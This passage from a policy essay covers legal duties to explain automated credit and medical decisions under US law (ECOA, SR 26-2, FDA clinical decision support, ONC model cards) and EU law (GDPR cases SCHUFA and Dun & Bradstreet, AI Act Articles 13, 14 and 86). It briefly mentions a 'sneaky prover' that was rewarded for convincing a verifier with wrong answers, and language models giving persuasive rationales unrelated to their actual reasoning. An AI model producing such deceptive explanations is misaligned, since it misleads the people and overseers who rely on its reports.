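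The withdrawal didn't change the law. The circulars interpreted a duty that comes from the act and Regulation B, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. The commentary's requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors scored is enough to reach the same conclusion as the circulars. But lenders lost a clear signal that the regulator cared about the question, and that may affect how much they spend on explanations.

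The CFPB then amended Regulation B in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April. The amendments cover liability for neutral policies that have unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They don't change the duty to give reasons for a refusal. The law firm Husch Blackwell gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

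The amendments may still weaken demand for readable models. Lenders use explanations to look for unfair effects as well as to write refusal letters, and the CFPB now holds that the act doesn't make lenders liable for unequal effects alone. A court may overturn that position, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

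Bank supervisors have loosened their expectations too. Since 2011, a document called SR 11-7 had guided banks on testing and controlling their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

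SR 26-2 covers ordinary credit-scoring models, including neural networks, but excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It puts little pressure on the design of the models it does cover. Where evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical, it suggests that banks might use interpretability measures or compare the model with others, and a bank could do either without changing the model.

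The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in autumn 2026 by giving its examiners a framework for reviewing generative AI and agents, including those that make credit decisions. The framework (OCC, 2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence" following an executive order, has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, and documentation and auditability. Examiners are to use these components to guide their judgment, and to look more closely at systems whose failure would do more harm. The framework seems more likely to produce records and controls than models whose reasons anyone can trust.

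Federal interest hasn't disappeared. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that lenders' use of rent and employment records could serve as a proxy for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). States are also becoming more active:

- State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.
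- State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left AI agents out of their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.
- Colorado has adopted AI rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

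The basic duty to give reasons looks likely to last, because only Congress can repeal the act, but the pressure on lenders to comply depends more on who is in office. Companies that have already built constrained models have little reason to abandon them, since these models lose little accuracy on large datasets, but a company choosing its first model today has less reason to fear that a federal examiner will object to SHAP.

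AI agents will be a harder test, because a monotonicity constraint needs a fixed list of inputs that a developer can put in order, and an agent that reads bank statements and emails doesn't have one. The agent can write a fluent list of reasons for a refusal, but the lender would need a way to know that those reasons drove the decision. One solution would be to let the agent collect the facts and leave the decision to a constrained scoring model, which could supply the reason codes.

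## European rights to an explanation of automated decisions

European law also requires reasons for a credit refusal, but the duty covers far more than lending. Most of it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. The 2024 AI Act adds duties for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, although a later amendment has delayed most of those about explanations.

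### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

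Articles 13 and 14 also require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains someone's data, and Article 15 requires the same when the person asks. The wording alone does not specify how much detail the organisation must give. The word "explanation" is used about automated decisions only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The preamble guides judges but creates no duty of its own.

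Recital 71 also comes closer than any other part of the GDPR to regulating the model. It says organisations should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and keep the risk of errors low. If anything, this favours the most accurate model over the most readable one.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first had to decide who owes this information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It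 also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA had no duty to the woman under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to give her an explanation but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed the gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so companies have to comply even if nobody complains.

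This made the bureau responsible for explaining the score, but did not settle what the explanation had to contain. It also left companies a way to avoid that responsibility without changing the model. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that whether a score counts as a decision depends mainly on how the lender uses it. The CJEU sent that question back to the German court. A lender could, for example, have its staff review each refusal properly and give the score less weight.

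Courts are still settling what counts as an automated decision. An Austrian consumer association has sued the online shop Universal Versand for automatically withholding options such as "buy now, pay later" from customers with poor credit ratings. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Austrian courts have asked the CJEU whether this is an automated decision too.

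### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment. The bureau appealed, claiming trade secrecy, and an Austrian federal court ruled against it in October 2019.

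Dun & Bradstreet had given CK some explanation. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with a refusal over €10 a month. Yet when she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the court's decision, the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough.

CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what an adequate explanation would contain. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She or an adviser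 could then have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's.

The CJEU gave her a right to have the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result.

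The invented applicant from the scorecard example, who scored 70 points and needed 120, would learn more about what to change from the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested than from American reason codes. A US lender could just list her card use and the age of her oldest account. A lender following the CJEU's suggestion might tell her that she would still have been 10 points short with very low card use, but would have passed with 135 if she had also missed no payments.

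A lender can produce this kind of explanation, usually called a counterfactual, by changing the inputs and running the model again. This works on any model, however opaque, without changes to it. But a counterfactual can reveal bad behavior in a model that a list of factors would not. A lender using Equifax's unconstrained neural network could simply name the loan balance in a US refusal letter, but to give a counterfactual about the balance, it would have to tell the applicant that owing more would have helped. Lenders would not want to send that letter, so the European standard gives them an extra reason to use monotonicity constraints.

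A counterfactual is a weaker reason than it looks, because the lender chooses which one to send. A model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs to vary, and at least one pair will probably give a sensible-sounding answer. A counterfactual also shows only what the model would have done with different data, so CK could receive an accurate one and still not know whether she was a bad risk.

The CJEU rejected Austria's rule that people generally had no right of access if access would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

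The customer gets a summary, while the formula may go to a judge, who can appoint an expert to test it. The expert's test is a much stronger check than the summary, but few people will reach that stage. In CK's case, the CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian federal court first found in CK's favour.

### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The act bans a few practices, and its strictest rules for the systems it allows apply to "high-risk" ones. Some of these are parts of regulated products, and others have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring staff or assessing people's creditworthiness.

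Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output.

Article 13 doesn't prescribe any form of model or define how much transparency is enough, though this wording is the best textual evidence of a demand for a different kind of model. A credit bureau that sold an opaque model with a SHAP display and a good manual would have a strong case that lenders could interpret the scores, and Article 13 doesn't entitle the applicant to anything.

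Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in the necessary measures or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it.

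Article 14 is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring legibility, because someone who has to decide whether to override an output needs a way to tell when it is wrong. Yet the provider could offer training, a dashboard and a stop button without changing the model. The article mentions the interpretation tools "available", which leaves room for separate explanation software. It also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch.

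Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is the only one of the three that gives a right to the person affected by a decision. That person can demand an explanation if a deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

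Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a human makes the final decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR probably covers most fully automated loan refusals.

Article 86 is also the easiest of the three to satisfy with words alone. A bank could tell an applicant that software had scored her application, that a loan officer had relied heavily on the score, and that her existing debts were the main reason for the refusal. The bank needs to know enough about the model to make the last statement truthfully, and a post-hoc method could supply that knowledge.

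Bulgarian courts have already asked the CJEU what Article 86 means. In one case, a customer sued by his phone company over unpaid bills argued that the article covered its automated billing, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Bulgarian court's first question, recorded in the CJEU's *Yettel Bulgaria* (2025), is whether the customer can find out how the company generated the invoices and from what parameters. In *Yettel Bulgaria II* (2026), the CJEU rejected as manifestly inadmissible another request involving the same parties.

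EU Law Radar reports that one question in another case, C-245/25, is whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if an expert has verified the output using their professional skills and experience. If so, a check that the answer is right would replace an account of the reasons. This could make legible outputs valuable, since an expert can verify them faster, but the person affected would have to trust the expert's judgment. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought in May that neither C-245/25 nor the original phone billing case could succeed under Article 86 yet, partly because of timing.

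### Which duties apply in December 2026

The timing became more complicated when EU legislators adopted an amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. There is no precise standard for Article 13 yet, though one could eventually favour readable models.

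The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out the postponements, which delay Articles 13 and 14 but do not change the act's general starting date.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
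| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 kept its date because the omnibus delays only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the consolidated text, under which every provision without its own date has applied since 2 August 2026.

People have formally had the right to an explanation since August, but it may not cover anything yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections, so a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Someone demanding an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators chose not to postpone that article.

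The deployer could also argue that its system is exempt. Under the amended Article 111, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the delayed rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today predates the start of those rules, so the exemption seems to cover all of them for now. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes.

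This exemption discourages legibility. A bank with an opaque scoring system can keep using it after December 2027 without taking on the new duties, but replacing it with a readable model may count as a significant change in design and make the whole act apply. The bank could avoid those duties by leaving the old model alone or by launching a new opaque one before the deadline.

The AI Act's other transparency rules don't fill the gap, because knowing that a machine wrote something doesn't help anyone tell whether it is right. Since August, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark synthetic content, with an extension to 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

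The GDPR, as the CJEU has interpreted it, is therefore the main source of enforceable explanation rights in December 2026. It may also change, since the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 and Kowalski reported in August that they were still before the European Parliament.

### Have companies changed their models?

A search of judgments, official texts and lawyers' commentary found no clear example of a company retraining, restricting or withdrawing a model because of these duties. In both credit-scoring cases, the companies disputed what they had to disclose. Neither judgment required a bureau to change how it builds its scores.

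The nearest thing to an example is SCHUFA's later behaviour. In 2025 it announced a new score built from 12 criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves. This is a change to the model, and a large one for a company that had refused to disclose its factors, which it considered trade secrets. But SCHUFA had faced public criticism over its secrecy for years, and the 2023 ruling didn't require a score that people could calculate by hand. The law may have contributed to the change without being the main cause.

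The GDPR may have influenced some companies' choice of model without leaving public evidence, since a bank that rejects a neural network because its lawyers are nervous has no reason to announce it. Still, a large effect should have left some trace in the seven years between the GDPR taking effect and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, especially since companies like Equifax advertised constrained models as a way to meet American legal requirements.

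### A market for legible models, or for plausible explanations?

The European rules arguably create demand for legible models. They apply to every competitor, so complying doesn't put a seller at a disadvantage. Lenders need scores they can explain, so they should prefer suppliers who provide them if the accuracy is similar. A company that may have to show its formula to a judge's expert is also safer if the formula behaves sensibly.

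How much a lender would pay for a readable model depends on how often applicants demand explanations. Suppose it handles 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000, and that 1% of the people refused, or 200, demand an explanation (all of these numbers are invented). If an opaque model's extra accuracy earns the lender €1 per application, a readable model has to save €500 per demand to make up for it. Software that produces counterfactuals automatically would cost far less than that. If a monotonicity constraint costs only 5 cents per application, it has to save only €25 per demand, and avoiding a few awkward letters might save enough. The rules could therefore plausibly make it worthwhile for lenders to accept cheap restrictions on a model, but not anything like the 20-point loss in the OpenAI experiment.

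One objection is that the rules reward explanations that sound right, and CK's case supports it. The explanation she received was short and easy to understand, and a public authority accepted it, although it didn't account for the decision. She had reason to doubt it only because her score was good and the operator had still refused her. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent an equally inaccurate explanation with a bad score, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The sneaky prover in the OpenAI experiment was similarly rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

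The CJEU requires an explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", so an explanation that describes a different one is unlawful, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the person who receives the explanation can't enforce this requirement without a way to test whether the explanation is true. On the evidence so far, this objection is more convincing than the argument from legal penalties, at least for models that lose a lot of accuracy when they are made readable.

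Regulators could check counterfactual explanations without requiring readable models. A counterfactual is a claim about what a model would do, so an inspector with access to the model and the applicant's records can test it by rerunning the model. If data protection authorities did this for a random sample of refusals, and chose which inputs to vary, a lender could no longer use a well-chosen example to hide a perverse model.

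## Medical software whose advice a doctor can check

US law on medical software rewards the seller for legibility, whereas European law gives an explanation to the person affected by a decision. If a doctor can check the basis of the software's advice, and the software meets three other conditions, it isn't a medical device and can be sold without a regulator's review. This rewards legibility more directly than anything in American lending law or the GDPR.

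### The exemption for clinical decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software from the legal definition of a device. One of the exempt categories is clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exemption, lists the four conditions that the software must meet:

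1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

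The FDA's examples of software that could pass include a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It compares the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details with a published guideline, and shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria for each treatment. It also reports any expected data that are missing from the record. A kidney specialist can open the guideline and check whether the patient qualifies, so the advice is legible in the full sense, at least for a doctor who accepts the guideline.

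The other conditions limit how much legibility can help a seller. Software that reads X-rays is a device however easy its findings are to check, and most of the AI devices the FDA has authorized read medical images. Software that advises patients is a device too. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), OpenAI handles this with wording, describing ChatGPT Health, its consumer product, as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center points out that the FDA can look beyond marketing to judge what a product is for, including at what the company knows about how customers use it. Neither the disclaimer nor the FDA's possible response to it depends on whether a patient can check the answers.

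### What the exemption is worth

Most makers of AI devices get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts exempt software with devices that face lengthy clinical trials. Many companies get through FDA review. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* puts the number of AI devices the agency had authorized by the end of 2025 at more than 1,400.

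Still, clearance takes time and money, and the maker has duties after the sale. Suppose clearance would cost a company $1 million and delay sales by a year, and the product would earn $3 million a year (invented numbers). The exemption is then worth about $4 million. If making the advice checkable lowered its accuracy enough to lose $500,000 a year in sales, the company would be ahead for eight years.

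Device status can also affect where a company can sell. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that device status could make it harder, or even impossible, to integrate advanced tools into the electronic patient records where doctors would use them. But ArentFox Schiff reports that buyers increasingly favor vendors that are ready for regulation. A hospital worried about being sued may prefer an FDA-cleared product to one whose maker decided for itself that it was exempt.

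### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The statute doesn't specify what a doctor needs in order to review a recommendation, so the FDA's interpretation matters a great deal. The agency published its interpretation in 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026, with a minor correction on 29 January. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Neither version is binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

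Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 text, which makes it possible to compare the two versions.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the software reaches its advice | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in whatever detail suits the user; this could include the logic or methods |
| Evidence behind it | Description of the data and the results of validation studies | The same |
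| The individual patient | Relevant facts about the patient, and any missing or unexpected data | The same |
| Presentation | Plain language | Plain language, with the most useful information first and no overload |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and on independent review | Fail the condition on independent review |
| One specific recommendation or risk score | A device | The FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |

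The FDA and outside lawyers disagree about how much the disclosure advice changed. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that the recommendations for independent review had "not fundamentally changed". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the agency now expects less detail, and welcome this for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. The wording supports them, because the FDA previously advised that companies should summarize the software's logic or methods, and now advises only that they could include them.

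Software can be just as legible with less disclosure. A doctor with two minutes can do more with three relevant facts about the patient than with forty pages on the algorithm. But a doctor who knows only that a program uses "statistical modelling" can't check how it reached a particular recommendation. The FDA still considers it helpful to show how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, and this makes the recommendation easier to check than a general description of the method does.

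The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions changed little in practice. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, and both are more likely when there is no time to consider other information. So an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, still counts as a medical device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that such software was already regulated, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

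In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. At the briefing, though, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails, because the test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the advice.

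That leaves some room for legible design. The time a doctor needs depends partly on the software, and an alert that a nurse could verify in ten seconds might allow proper review even in a hurry. But the guidance itself comes close to excluding urgent tools outright, and few companies would risk a product on one official's answer. The exemption therefore gives developers of urgent tools little reason to make their output easier to check, even though undetected errors do the most damage there.

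The FDA has relaxed its approach most for software that gives a single answer. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score or a specific recommendation as a device function, so developers had an incentive to list several options even when only one made sense. The FDA now intends not to regulate many of these products if they meet the other conditions, including independent review. This makes legibility more valuable, because more kinds of software can now use it to avoid regulation.

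But risk scores are hard to check. If a program estimates that a patient has a 12% risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, the doctor can check the inputs and read the validation studies. No document can show that 12% is right for this patient, though, and the estimate wouldn't be proved wrong whether the patient survived the year or died. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that such products may put patients at risk if nobody has validated them properly. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that the looser rules make safety research more urgent.

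### Does the exemption change the model or the paperwork?

One of the FDA's examples of software that fails is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and told doctors about its purpose, intended patients and general performance. The program fails because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it considered, whether the developer tested it on data separate from the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

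The developer could fix all of this without changing the model. It could list the inputs and describe the datasets in a manual, and use a post-hoc method such as SHAP to identify the influential variables. The FDA's other example of failure, a ranked list of depression treatments drawn from a database of studies, needs links to the full studies, a note of which ones best match the patient, and the warnings from the drugs' labels. Those additions would help a doctor more than the manual would, but they too would mostly change how the output is presented.

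The FDA also does not require evidence that doctors catch errors. The statute refers to what the software is intended to enable. The guidance says that developers may need to test usability in some cases, but Deoras said in March that the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would be enough. A company can therefore claim the exemption without measuring the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, which is d in the formula for a buyer's benefit. *Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024), a paper for a food and drug law symposium, had already called for criteria to decide when an AI tool is explainable enough for independent review.

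Language models make this gap more important. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address AI directly, even though the FDA announced it as an AI measure. When asked about language models at the briefing, Deoras said that software using one may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, which just repeats the statute's wording. A model that writes a persuasive rationale for every recommendation might appear to qualify, even if the rationale had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

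The exemption may also influence which information a model uses. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research. In its heart-risk example, adding genetic variants with no established relevance turns the software into a device. A company that leaves out a new but useful predictor to stay exempt may make its model less accurate. That loss would be a kind of legibility cost, because the company left the predictor out to keep the advice within what a doctor can evaluate. How often companies do this, and how much accuracy they lose, is unknown.

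### Answer services that cite their sources

OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for clinicians that Daniel Nadler founded in 2021, is the best-known product that fits the exemption's idea of reviewable advice. According to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, it answers clinical questions by combining peer-reviewed literature from licensed sources, with citations in the text. Verified US health professionals can use it for free. The company's figures suggest that hundreds of thousands of clinicians use it regularly.

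This is close to what the FDA describes. One of the agency's examples of software that passes is a program that ranks cancer drugs for a patient. It identifies the full reports of the studies it relies on, summarizes the strength of each, and shows which ones best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics. A service that cites journal articles already does some of this.

Neither OpenEvidence nor its lawyers seem to have said publicly that the company added citations to qualify for the exemption. aiformedical, an unofficial guide to medical AI products, suggests treating the service as clinical reference material unless somebody uses it for advice on a specific patient, a use that could change its legal obligations. This outsider's opinion carries little weight, but if it is right, the law matters less to the design than it seems, because a service for looking up medical literature would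 have citations anyway.

Customer demand is a simpler explanation. Doctors learn to ask what a claim is based on, and a service that couldn't show them would struggle to attract them. OpenAI included citations to medical literature when it launched a version of ChatGPT for individual US clinicians, in competition with free services from OpenEvidence and Doximity. When competitors offer the same feature to the same customers, those customers probably want it. It's harder to tell how much they would pay for it, since they get these services free.

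Citations change the product more than a manual does, because the system has to find documents before it can base an answer on them. They don't show whether the company trained its model to write answers that are easier to check, or accepted any loss of accuracy. The documents may even make answers more accurate by giving the model better information, in which case there is no legibility cost.

A citation also helps only if the doctor reads the source. The link saves the doctor a literature search, but reading even one paper is a lot of work between appointments. If the cited trial takes twenty minutes to read and the patient is in the room, the doctor will often rely on the summary, even though a real article doesn't always support the sentence that cites it.

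### Model cards in health records software

While the FDA was relaxing its guidance, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) was abandoning an attempt to make AI developers describe their products to hospitals. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records.

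From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People in the industry call these descriptions model cards. The rule also required developers to apply risk management to the tools.

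A model card describes a tool as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular alert is right. In the buyer's formula, it gives the hospital a better estimate of p, the model's accuracy, but has little effect on d. That estimate can still help the hospital avoid buying a bad tool.

A sepsis tool from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, shows both the need for such information and its limits. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the tool on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. A card describing how Epic had validated the tool could have prompted hospitals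 to ask harder questions, but they would have been misled if it had only repeated Epic's figures.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement, arguing that nobody had shown the cards to be useful. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended them. ONC's reason is weaker than it sounds because the requirement had been in force for less than a year, which is little time for hospitals to choose products differently and for anyone to measure the result. The cards could still be useful even if few doctors open them, since a hospital's purchasing committee has to read a card only once.

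The agency released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and eliminated the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. ONC had significantly scaled back its original proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026), but it still removed the cards.

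ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The old requirement will therefore end within weeks. ONC justifies the rule as a whole by arguing that lighter requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need and bring more competitors into the market. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make records software, welcomed the rule in general but didn't mention model cards.

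The repeal will be a useful test of demand. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and developers can update the cards they have already written fairly cheaply. If developers still provide the cards in 2027 without a legal requirement, hospitals want them. If developers stop, either hospitals never used the cards or they lack the bargaining power to insist on them.

### Trials instead of explanations

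Some people think medicine shouldn't pay for software to explain its advice. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. If a trial can show the same for software, a doctor may not need to follow its reasoning.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good example. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

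Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists using AI had to do 44% fewer readings.

For a hospital, the trial's results are better evidence than an explanation. They reflect the AI's accuracy, the errors radiologists caught, and the errors they missed under working conditions. Nobody had to guess d, because the trial measured the results of the AI and radiologists together.

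The trial doesn't show that checking is unnecessary, though. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones, so radiologists could partly check its output. Because the trial compared AI support with no AI support, it can't show how much the marks contributed or what a more legible system would have achieved.

Trials are also slow. The researchers enrolled the last women in December 2022, and had to wait two years to find out who developed cancer between screenings. Their full results came out more than three years after enrolment ended. Unlike a drug, software may go through several new versions in that time, and the trial tested only one. Trials of a general answer service would be even harder to run, since doctors can ask it about any disease.

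The FDA is considering a quicker kind of test, which it raised in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that some products might have to show they are competent at their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do. The FDA would sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports this approach but doesn't want it to cover software that isn't legally a device.

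Many doctors seem to prefer relying on a test. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these tools. This is awkward for the idea behind the exemption, which relies on doctors to do the checking. Holding companies responsible would also weaken demand for legibility, since a doctor who isn't liable for the software's mistakes has less reason to choose software whose mistakes are easy to find.

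### Alex London's case for accuracy

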